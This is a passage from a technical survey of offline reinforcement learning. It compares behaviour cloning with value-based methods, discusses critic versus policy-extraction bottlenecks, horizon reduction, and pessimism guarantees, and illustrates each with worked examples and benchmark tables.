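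| Flawless | 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Flawless | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Errs on 1% of steps | 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Errs on 1% of steps | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

These are upper limits, not predictions of each method's score. But Kumar and colleagues also prove that with flawless data, no offline method can do better than about $SH/N$ in the worst case, so value learning has no general advantage on such data.

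### Corridors and ledges

Suppose the storeroom robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor 100 steps long, with a reward of 1 at the far end. On open floor, veering left, going straight and veering right all keep it moving. A fourth action drops the parcel and ends the run with no reward. One of the 100 steps passes through a narrow doorway, where only going straight works. The operator who recorded the data made a fatal choice 2% of the time at every step.

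A clone repeats the fatal choices in its data at the same rate, 2% per step, so it completes all 100 steps $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of the time. A value learner can learn from the rewards that dropping the parcel never helps. On open floor, its ranking of the other three actions doesn't matter. It needs to choose the one right action only at the doorway. If it gets that step wrong 5% of the time, it succeeds 95% of the time.

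On a ledge, where only one action is safe at every step, the clone still succeeds 13% of the time, as it does in the corridor. The value learner succeeds only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of the time because it has to be right 100 times in a row. If the operator had never made a mistake, the clone would succeed every time in both the corridor and the ledge.

Kumar and colleagues call states like the doorway *critical states*. A state is non-critical if it has a large set of actions whose optimal values are within $\epsilon/H$ of the best, while every other action is clearly worse. They prove that if no policy spends more than about $1/H$ of its time in critical states, a policy-constraint method can do at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, that allows about one critical step per trajectory.

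The proof assumes that the data includes every action in every state several times. A flawless expert never provides such data, so the result applies to experts who sometimes vary their actions.

Deliberately noisy data can help even more. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound for value learning on such data that grows as $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning an expert grows as $H$. But at the setting that gives $\sqrt{H}$, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible return, so it indicates a trend without guaranteeing a good policy.

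### Tests on expert and noisy data

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, a hand-written controller provided expert data, and a noisier version provided an equal amount of data that included failures. The table gives success rates in percent. "Tuned" means the researchers adjusted the regularization by looking at the learned Q-values, without test runs.

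| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Without tuning, CQL had no consistent advantage on expert data. Switching from expert to noisy data made a bigger difference than changing the algorithm, probably because the critic learned from the failures in the noisy data which actions to avoid. The gap between cloning expert data and running CQL on noisy data grew with task length, from 59 points on the 40-step task to 71 on the 80-step task. But the table doesn't include filtered cloning on the noisy data, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

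In the medium ant maze, cloning (53.2%) and tuned CQL (55.9%) performed similarly on expert data. When the data came from more varied starting points, CQL reached 67.0% and cloning 55.2%. In the large maze, neither method got above about 5%. On seven Atari games with noisy data, CQL clearly beat a one-step method, even though the researchers had tuned the one-step method with test runs.

### Sparse rewards and a missing baseline

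Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared CQL, behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer while varying one property of the data or task at a time. To make rewards sparse on D4RL's running tasks, they withheld every reward until the last step and then gave the total. They also used robomimic, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, with data from a learning agent at various stages of training. D4RL results are normalized scores, and robomimic results are success rates averaged over lifting a cube and moving a can:

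| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, rewards at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, one reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, dense rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, sparse rewards | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

Delaying the rewards until the end of each trajectory halved CQL's score on D4RL, even though the states and actions were the same. CQL has to propagate the final reward back one step at a time, whereas the Decision Transformer receives the return-to-go at every step.

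This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who count sparse rewards among the conditions that favour value learning. In their theory, though, sparsity only limits how much a trajectory can earn, and the lookup table carries values back exactly. The D4RL test also puts value learning at a disadvantage because the final reward is the sum of everything earned during the run. Two runs that end with the same state and action can therefore receive different rewards, which a Q-function based only on the current state and action can't predict. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it doesn't explain CQL's failure on robomimic, where it moved the can successfully at most 2% of the time even with dense rewards.

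They next sorted the D4RL trajectories by return and trained on only the best part. CQL needed about 5% of the data to reach its highest score, and the Decision Transformer about 20%. Cloning did best with the top 20–40%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes hurt CQL but never hurt the Decision Transformer. When they added random actions to the data, cloning's performance fell much more than that of the other two. CQL did best when the environment was highly random and the data were poor.

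Longer tasks hurt CQL more than the other methods, which is the opposite of what the horizon bounds suggest. Those bounds apply when values are stored exactly in a lookup table, but a neural critic makes a new error at each backup, and a longer task requires more backups.

The main comparison omits filtered cloning, a natural baseline when every trajectory has a single final reward. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) includes it. On robomimic and sparse-reward D4RL, a small network that cloned only the better trajectories matched or beat the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer's advantage over plain cloning may therefore come largely from its ability to ignore bad trajectories, which a simple filter can also do.

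### Why human demonstrations favour imitation

Robomimic comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. Kumar and colleagues cite the paper as one of several studies in which cloning all the data, or only the best part of it, did better than offline reinforcement learning. Bhargava and colleagues also recommend cloning or the Decision Transformer for human demonstrations.

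Several features of the human data make values hard to learn. Each task has only 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, or 300 from a group of mixed skill. Every demonstration receives the same reward at the end, so a clumsy one differs from a skilful one mainly in taking longer. Across three of the mixed-skill datasets, *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) counts 174,614 transitions in 900 demonstrations, an average of 194 steps each. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is discounted to only 0.14 at the start of an average demonstration, and the differences in value between early actions are even smaller. People also choose actions based on what they did earlier, which a Q-function of the current state can't represent.

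Imitation doesn't always beat value learning on human demonstrations. In Kumar and colleagues' results on four robot-hand tasks with such data, cloning averaged 57.6% and tuned CQL averaged 57.8%. CQL was better at using a hammer, cloning was better at opening a door, and both failed completely at moving a ball.

Many of these clones were also weak by current standards. On D4RL, Bhargava and colleagues' clone had 77,400 parameters, and CQL had 1.1 million. A clone built on a diffusion or flow model can represent several operators' habits without averaging them, so a value-based method should have to beat such clones too.

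### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Recent robot systems combine the two approaches by using values to label data and imitation to train the policy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it generates those movements by flow matching. Its training method, RECAP, repeats four steps:

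1. The robot attempts a task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. A program labels each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with their labels as an extra input. At deployment, the input is always "positive".

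This is *advantage conditioning*. Suppose the value network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 100 more steps. If it predicts 30 more once the robot has taken 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, and the advantage is +20. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction at that point is 90 instead, the advantage is −40.

The value network learns from the observed outcomes of whole attempts, so its targets don't require bootstrapping or value estimates for unseen actions. Like one-step methods, it estimates the value of average past behaviour. Amin and colleagues consider this approach less effective in principle than an off-policy Q-function, but found it simple and very reliable.

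By the company's own measurements, adding the robot's attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, fine-tuning on demonstrations alone already brought success close to the maximum, and further training mainly made the policy faster. This suggests that a flow policy trained by imitation is a strong baseline, although its pretraining had also used advantage labels. A policy trained on the same T-shirt data with AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. AWR gives poor actions little weight, while advantage conditioning uses them as examples of the "negative" label.

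*ROVE*, the humanoid system, tests this more directly. It used the same critic to label all the data for an advantage-conditioned policy and to select the best segments for filtered behavior cloning. The advantage-conditioned policy had the higher average success rate, so the segments that filtering discarded were apparently useful. Each policy had only 20 test runs on one task and 30 on the other, so small differences in success rate are weak evidence.

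This approach depends on accurate values. Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-ValueRL*, trained policies on up to 120 hours of mixed-quality recordings per task. Plain cloning improved little after 50 hours, while value-guided training continued to improve. They then compared value networks that saw different amounts of recent video:

| Input to the value network | Inserting a chip | Taking blocks apart |
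|---|---|---|
| Current images only | 28% | 44% |
| Plus 5 past frames | 46% | 60% |
| Plus 30 past frames | 30% | 42% |

The failures on the chip task resemble the corridor example. People rarely fumbled the grasp, so the plain clone made the fewest grasping errors. But they often hesitated and retried at the millimetre-wide slot, and the clone copied that. Selecting high-value actions reduced insertion errors but removed some ordinary grasping examples, which led to more failures early in the task.

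Success at chip insertion rose from 46% to 86% after three more rounds of 500 real attempts each. Much of the improvement in RECAP and *ROVE* also comes from new attempts, which expose the policy's mistakes in a way that a fixed dataset can't.

### Choosing between them

Filtered imitation is the better starting point if many recorded trajectories complete the whole task well and the environment is predictable. The number of good trajectories matters more than the size of the dataset. Keeping the best 10% of 300 demonstrations leaves 30, and by the bound above, cutting the data to a tenth makes the performance loss from missing states ten times larger.

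Learned values are more useful than filtered imitation when no single trajectory shows the whole route. Filtering can remove necessary steps. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that discards episodes with below-average rewards and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm. It reports improvements on D4RL. In the original storeroom data, however, the three runs average 2, 0.5 and 5 in reward per step, so this filter would keep only the run that starts at the shelves. It would discard the step that carries the parcel in from the door, and no algorithm could then stitch that step into a route.

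Value learning also has an advantage over filtered imitation when outcomes are random, because a filter that ranks trajectories by return keeps the ones that were lucky. Failures in the dataset also give value learning an advantage if the critic can learn from them which actions to avoid.

A long horizon can favour either method. A cloned policy has more chances to repeat a demonstrator's mistakes, but a bootstrapped critic can accumulate error over more steps, especially if the only reward comes at the end. On long tasks, value learning is most likely to beat filtered imitation when most steps allow many good actions and rewards are frequent. If the only reward comes at the end but the data include both successes and failures, a value network trained on observed outcomes, like RECAP's, avoids the long chain of backups but loses some ability to stitch together parts of different trajectories.

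## What limits performance when data are plentiful

A policy can fail even when its critic is good, and the critic itself can be badly wrong even if the dataset contains every action. Yet researchers have usually blamed an inaccurate critic when value learning does no better than imitation, and most of the remedies described so far try to protect the critic from unseen actions. Two large studies led by Seohong Park in 2024 and 2025 looked for what still limits performance once a standard remedy is in place and data are plentiful.

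### The critic or the extraction step

Park and colleagues (2024) consider three possible bottlenecks. The critic's values may be wrong, policy extraction may make poor use of good values, or the policy may act badly in states that arise only at deployment.

One study compared the critic with the policy extraction step by training them on different amounts of data. It used only methods that learn values independently of the policy, such as implicit Q-learning (IQL) and the one-step method, so that the same critic could be used with several kinds of extraction. The results form a grid, with one cell for each combination of critic data and policy data. The bottleneck is the component, critic or policy, whose additional data accounts for most of the improvement in scores.

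Filling these grids for eight environments took 15,488 training runs. The researchers compared advantage-weighted regression (AWR) with following the critic's gradient under a cloning penalty, and with taking the highest-valued of several cloned actions. These are average scores over some of the grids, and they are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset and critic | AWR | Gradient with cloning penalty | Best of several samples |
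|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL walker, one-step | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method matched or beat AWR in every setting but one of the 16, the robot arm in the last row. On the ExORL walker, switching critics changed the gradient method's score by 2 points, while switching from AWR to the gradient method roughly doubled the score. Park and colleagues tuned each extraction method separately in every cell, so poor tuning of AWR can't explain the gap. In the large ant maze, where rewards are sparse and trajectories are long, the choice of critic mattered more than the extraction method.

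### Why weighted cloning wastes a good critic

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's poor results. One, described earlier, is that AWR is confined to the region that the recorded actions span. On the ExORL walker, AWR's actions clustered around zero, while the gradient method's actions were more spread out. An untreated critic is dangerous because the policy is free to move away from the data. That freedom probably helps here because ExORL's data cover the action range well and the cloning penalty still limits the movement.

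AWR also learns from few examples at a time. A transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 transitions with a weight of $e^2$. If a batch has one transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ and a thousand with a weight of $e^2$, the single transition has three quarters of the total weight. On a maze dataset of only 100,000 transitions, AWR with a high temperature setting severely overfitted.

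Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses weights that are always positive, so training can raise the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. This would be harmless if each state had many recorded actions, because raising one action's probability would lower the others'. But when each state appears only once in the data, a large network can memorize the single action recorded there, reducing AWR to behavior cloning.

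These problems affect how each method responds to more data. In a maze task where a four-legged robot had to reach changing goals, AWR improved mainly with more policy data at every setting. The gradient method depended on policy data when the cloning penalty was strong and on critic data when it was weak. With a penalty in between, it did well at every combination of policy and critic data tested, even with 100,000 transitions.

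### Errors in states met at deployment

To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between a policy's actions and those of a near-optimal expert on three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states the policy reached when it acted. They then continued training IQL policies online, after offline training, in six D4RL tasks: two ant mazes, a kitchen task and three robot-hand tasks.

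In many of these tasks, only the error on the policy's own states fell as performance improved, while the errors on training and held-out states often stayed flat. The error on the policy's own states also predicted performance best of the three. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already do about as well as they can on states like those in the data, and that the main problem is often how the policy generalizes to other states.

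The link between performance and errors on the policy's own states supports the second half of that conclusion better than the flat errors support the first half. Online training adds data from the states that the policy visits, so accuracy should improve there first. Errors can also stay flat and still be large, and where several actions are equally good, even a perfect policy may choose different ones from the expert.

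If unfamiliar states limit performance, a dataset that covers more states should help, even if its actions are worse. Park and colleagues collected data from experts with different amounts of random noise in their actions. Performance generally improved as noise increased, in both a maze and a pen-handling task. Kumar and colleagues also found that noisy data helped, but attributed the benefit to training the critic on examples of actions that fail. Noise adds both new states and bad actions, so neither experiment shows which helped more.

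Park and colleagues also tried correcting the policy during deployment. *On-the-fly policy extraction* (OPEX) shifts each proposed action in the direction that raises its estimated value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

If the policy outputs a motor command of 0.20, the critic's slope there is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the robot uses $0.20 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.35$. *Test-time training* instead continues to train the policy on the states encountered during deployment, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Neither method changes the critic or needs rewards from deployment. Both improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks tested, often by a wide margin.

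These corrections rely on the critic's gradient in states the data may not cover, where extrapolation error should be largest. Their success suggests the critic generalized better than the policy, at least near the policy's own actions. But OPEX also adjusts actions in states the data cover, so part of the gain may come from better policy extraction.

### A billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether existing methods could solve much harder tasks given enough data. They used four tasks from OGBench: moving eight cubes, steering a humanoid through a giant maze, and two versions of the puzzle Lights Out, which a robot arm plays by pressing buttons. Scripted controllers collected up to a billion transitions for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

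The experiments were designed to remove every difficulty except the tasks themselves. Agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and test goals that might require generalizing beyond the data were dropped. A separate check confirmed that the same scripts produced data good enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. The methods were cloning with a flow policy, IQL, soft actor-critic with a cloning penalty, and contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates, without bootstrapping, how likely an action is to lead to a goal. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and on the other tasks success often levelled off far below 100%. Enlarging the actor-critic's networks to as many as 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, helped on some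 tasks but not enough to master any of the hardest. Changing the network type, learning rate, batch size or regularization didn't help consistently either.

### How errors add up over a long task

Park and colleagues suspected that the horizon limits performance when data are plentiful, and tested this on a *combination lock*. The lock has $H$ states in a row and two actions. In each state, one randomly chosen action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the last state, which requires learning all $H$ correct actions. The data cover every state and action evenly, so the agent has no unseen actions to overvalue.

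One experiment compared an ordinary DQN on a combination-lock task with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using the critic. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the ordinary DQN's performance fell faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and slower learning gave little or no improvement.

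Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why a critic can fit its targets well and still be wrong. Suppose that a fixed policy follows one path of $H$ steps, without discounting. Let $e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$ be the amount by which the critic misses its one-step target at step $t$. If the value at the end is exact, the error at the start is the sum of all the misses:

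$$Q_0 - Q_0^\pi = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

If each of 4,096 steps adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the value estimate at the first step is off by about 410. If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum grows with $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and the typical error is still 6.4. The squared-error training loss is 0.01 in both cases. A discount factor limits the accumulation of errors to roughly the effective horizon, but it also gives little weight to more distant rewards.

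### Shortening the horizon

The 64-step targets are $n$-step returns, like those that CPQL mixes. They reduce the number of backups by a factor of $n$, but they also carry over the effects of any poor actions recorded in those steps. Xu and colleagues estimate the combined effect on the value of the starting state as

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar A^2$$

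where $L$ is the average squared miss and $\bar A$ is the average amount of return that each recorded action loses compared with the policy's own choice. With $H = 4{,}096$ and $L = 0.01$, the typical errors are:

| Steps per target | No loss per action | Loss of 0.001 | Loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 35.9 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 40.3 |

Long targets are best when the recorded actions are nearly optimal, and much worse when they aren't. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing some of the correct actions in the combination lock's data with wrong ones. At the lowest replacement rate, 88% of the 64-step segments contained no wrong action, but the 64-step learner's values still diverged.

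In the 2025 study, adding $n$-step returns to the actor-critic, with no other change, substantially improved its results on many of the tasks, so the scripted data were apparently good enough over short stretches. But it didn't help with every task, because a long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn. For example, the best next step towards a distant goal in a maze can depend on the entire layout.

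Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that policies trained on distant goals also learn to rely less on the goal in general, because a distant goal gives little information about the next action. For example, a robot can move three objects to their final places in six different orders, so it is hard to infer from the final arrangement which object it picked up first. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving trained policies a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals. Behavior-cloned policies that had trained on more distant goals were much worse at reaching even these subgoals, while policies trained with reinforcement learning were less affected.

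A hierarchical policy avoids distant goals by splitting the decision in two. One part chooses a subgoal, and the other chooses actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined this with a shorter horizon for the critic in a method called SHARSA, after the sequence of state, high-level action, reward, state and high-level action in its training data. To choose an action, it takes three steps:

1. A cloned policy proposes several subgoals, which are states that the recorded runs might reach $n$ steps later.
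2. A critic scores the subgoals and SHARSA takes the best. The critic learns from recorded $n$-step segments, using the SARSA target of the one-step methods.
3. Another cloned policy chooses an action that leads towards the subgoal.

SHARSA chooses subgoals by sampling rather than by following the critic's gradient, the method the 2024 study recommended for actions. A subgoal is a state, and in the button puzzle a slightly altered state may be meaningless because each button is either on or off. A variant, double SHARSA, also samples several low-level actions and chooses among them with a second critic.

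SHARSA and its variant were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but they didn't master all of them, and more data sometimes made the results worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that two levels only reduce the build-up of error, and that SHARSA assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short segments.

Apart from any effect on the horizon, hierarchy may also help by letting an agent reuse behavior across similar situations. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can use the same movements to turn any corner in a maze. If subgoals describe the turn relative to the robot, good examples from one corner can make up for poor data at another. On high-dimensional tasks, their method, which learns relative subgoals, outperformed hierarchical methods that use absolute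 ones.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The 2024 study found that the critic often wasn't the main bottleneck, while the 2025 study found that the critic's errors grew with the length of the task, or horizon. The conclusions differ largely because of how the experiments were designed. In 2025, Park and colleagues deliberately removed the bottlenecks they had found a year earlier by using more flexible policies and datasets 100 times larger. The remaining problem was the horizon, which had already mattered in the large ant maze in 2024.

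The same design removed most of the distribution shift, because the data covered the tasks broadly and the test goals stayed within that coverage. The 2025 results therefore show that value learning can fail on long tasks even when unseen actions cause little trouble. The experiments did not test whether a billion narrow records, such as those of doctors who all avoid the same drug, would make overvalued actions harmless.

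All the critics in the 2024 study learned only from recorded actions, and all three extraction methods kept the policy near the data. The results therefore describe what limits performance with these remedies in place, and removing them could bring extrapolation error back.

### What a short segment can hide

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that training on short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable. In its smallest example, an agent turns left or right once and then walks down a corridor where it has no further choices. A left turn earns a reward of 1 at the end, and a right turn earns nothing. Segments that begin after the turn and stop before the reward are identical for both turns, so no algorithm trained only on such segments can tell which turn is better, however much data it has.

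In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a penalty after the segment ends. With ten steps and a penalty of 100, a greedy policy appears to earn 10 but actually loses 90. They call a problem *H-sufficient* if segments of length $H$ contain enough information to identify the best policy.

The proof doesn't apply directly to $n$-step returns or SHARSA. These methods can train on segments that include the turn, and they add a value estimate for what follows each segment. If the corridor's states record which way the agent turned, bootstrapping can carry the final reward back to that choice. If they don't, one-step Q-learning fails too, because it averages the two outcomes, and only a learner that sees the whole trajectory can connect the turn to the reward. Nidadala and Guthi describe their result as complementing the 2025 study.

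### Letting the length vary

Methods from 2026 try to get the benefits of long targets without copying bad actions. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, train a function $G(s, s^+, k)$ to predict the reward collected on the way from state $s$ to state $s^+$ in $k$ steps. Their method, VAST, then looks for the best combination of length and subgoal:

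$$V(s) = \max_{k,\,s_k}\big[G(s,s_k,k) + \gamma^k V(s_k)\big]$$

VAST can follow a recorded run for a few steps and switch to another before the first goes wrong. On 30 easier OGBench tasks, it averaged 64% success, compared with 59% for the best alternative. On 20 harder ones, it averaged 12%, compared with 7%, and it succeeded only 1% of the time at moving four cubes. VAST might also favour lucky outcomes in a random environment, because it takes a maximum over the states that the agent happens to reach.

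*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (LQL; Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and uses longer segments only to set limits on its value estimates. If a recorded run collected a total reward of 3 over five steps and reached a state worth 4, then, without discounting, its first action must be worth at least 7. LQL raises an estimate of 5 for that action but leaves an estimate of 9 unchanged. A matching penalty lowers a later estimate if it implies a better result than acting optimally from an earlier state. In a random environment these limits hold only on average, so a lucky run can push an estimate too high.

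Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target. It samples several actions from a clone and continues along the recorded run only if the critic assigns the recorded action a value at least as high as that of every sampled action. Otherwise it stops and bootstraps. On the corrupted combination lock, HQL's values were more accurate than those of the one-step and 64-step learners at every length. In robot tasks, 77% of its targets covered only one step and none covered more than six, so its advantage comes from choosing which targets to extend.

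HQL's headline result, 74% average success compared with 49% for the best method using fixed-length targets, comes after a million steps of additional online training. Its results from offline data alone are much lower:

| Task | HQL, offline only | HQL, after online training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ant maze | 1% | 87% |
| Moving three cubes | 12% | 54% |
| Largest humanoid maze | 10% | 28% |
| Average of six groups of tasks | 40% | 74% |

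LQL averaged 34% offline and 62% after online training in the same comparison.

HQL also depends on the critic's ranking of actions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the recorded action at the shelves is lifting the parcel, worth 5, and the clone happens to propose throwing it, which the critic values at 8. HQL then rejects the lift and bootstraps from the throw.

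## What pessimism guarantees and where it fails

HQL goes wrong at the shelves because it compares two estimates without accounting for how much data supports each. Pessimism accounts for this and, unlike most of the remedies so far, has proven guarantees on the final policy's performance. The proofs are easiest to follow in a problem with only one decision.

### A lower bound for each action

A *bandit* is a problem with a single state, in which the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data contain 100 pulls of arm A, which average 0.6, and two pulls of arm B, which average 1.0. A greedy learner picks the highest average. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty that depends on the number of pulls $n$:

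$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent rewards exceeds the true mean by more than this amount with probability at most 1/20.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Greed picks B and pessimism picks A. Arm B would need six perfect pulls in a row before its lower bound (0.50) overtook A's.

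Jiang and Xie show what the pessimistic learner gains. Let $R(a)$ be an arm's true mean, $R^-(a)$ its lower bound, $\hat a$ the pessimistic choice and $a^*$ the best arm. If all the lower bounds hold, then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The learner loses at most the amount by which it underrates the best arm. If A is the best arm and its average is off by no more than its penalty, the loss is at most 0.24. If B is the best arm, the same calculation gives 1.73, which is no guarantee because rewards only go up to 1. The argument also works for any other arm in place of $a^*$, so the learner always does nearly as well as the best of the arms that have plenty of data. A greedy learner's guarantee depends on the largest error across all the arms.

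### Covering one policy or every policy

With many steps, each policy plays the part of an arm. The data rarely contain complete runs of the policy in question, so theorists count how often the data contain the steps it would take. Their coverage coefficient extends the $C^*$ from the comparison of cloning with value learning to any policy $\pi$. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends on a state-action pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data, then

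$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

*Single-policy coverage* means that $C_\pi$ is finite for one good policy. *All-policy coverage* means that $C_\pi$ stays below the same finite limit for every policy the learner might choose.

Suppose the storeroom data contain 1,000 steps, of which 400 carry a parcel in, 100 lift one onto a shelf and none throw one. Ignoring discounting, a policy that carries the parcel in and lifts it spends half its steps on each action. The ratios are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the policy's coefficient is the larger one, 5. A policy that throws the parcel has an infinite coefficient. These data therefore have single-policy coverage but not all-policy coverage.

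Jiang and Xie give a guarantee for a pessimistic learner. Compared with any policy $\pi$ that it could have chosen, and ignoring a constant, its expected return falls short by at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $n$ is the number of transitions, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies. The corresponding guarantee without pessimism replaces $C_\pi$ with the largest coefficient of any policy. In the storeroom that changes a 5 to infinity.

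Even someone who designs the dataset may be unable to achieve all-policy coverage. If an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are over a million paths. At least one path must get less than a millionth of the data, so a policy that follows it has a coefficient of over a million. In some problems with a simpler structure, one well-chosen dataset covers every policy reasonably well.

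In 2021, Jin, Yang and Wang proved a guarantee of this kind for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved one the same year for lookup tables, where the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if an expert collected the data and $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general.

It isn't obvious how large a penalty to subtract from each policy's estimated return. The right size depends on $C_\pi$, which depends on where the policy would go, and the learner doesn't know that. Jiang and Xie describe a way around the problem:

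1. For each policy, keep every candidate Q-function that satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data, allowing for sampling error.
2. Score the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these Q-functions gives it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

A Q-function that values throwing the parcel at −10 fits the storeroom data as well as one that values it at 8, so a pessimistic estimate uses the lower value for a policy that throws. The Q-functions that fit the data differ much less on the value of lifting, so pessimism only slightly lowers the estimated value of a policy that lifts.

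Deep methods only approximate the pessimism used in the proofs. CQL, for example, also lowers values, but Che points out that it doesn't meet the proofs' requirement that estimates stay within a region that probably contains the true values.

### When the function class can't hold its own targets

The proofs also make assumptions about the class of functions that the learner can represent. One assumption, *realizability*, is that the class contains the true Q-function. In supervised learning, where the labels are fixed, it is usually enough for the class to contain the true function. In value learning, the targets change with each pass, and the learner has to be able to represent them too. *Bellman completeness* is the assumption that the Bellman target computed from any function in the class is also in the class.

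Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that value estimates can diverge without completeness, even with unlimited data. In a simple version of their example, there are two states, both lead to the second, and every reward is 0. All the true values are therefore 0. The learner has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and values the states at $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. But the target for both states is $2\gamma\theta$, and no function in the class gives both states the same value unless that value is 0. If half the data come from each state, the least-squares fit is

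$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{6\gamma}{5}\,\theta$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each pass multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08. Unless $\theta$ starts at 0, it doubles about every nine passes, even though the data have full coverage.

A larger network isn't a reliable fix, because every function added to the class brings a new target that the class must also contain. A richer class can therefore violate completeness more than a smaller one. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people can rarely check completeness in practice. The three-step method above demands less than most because it needs completeness only for the policy it is compared with, and just realizability for the others.

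### Good coverage may not be enough

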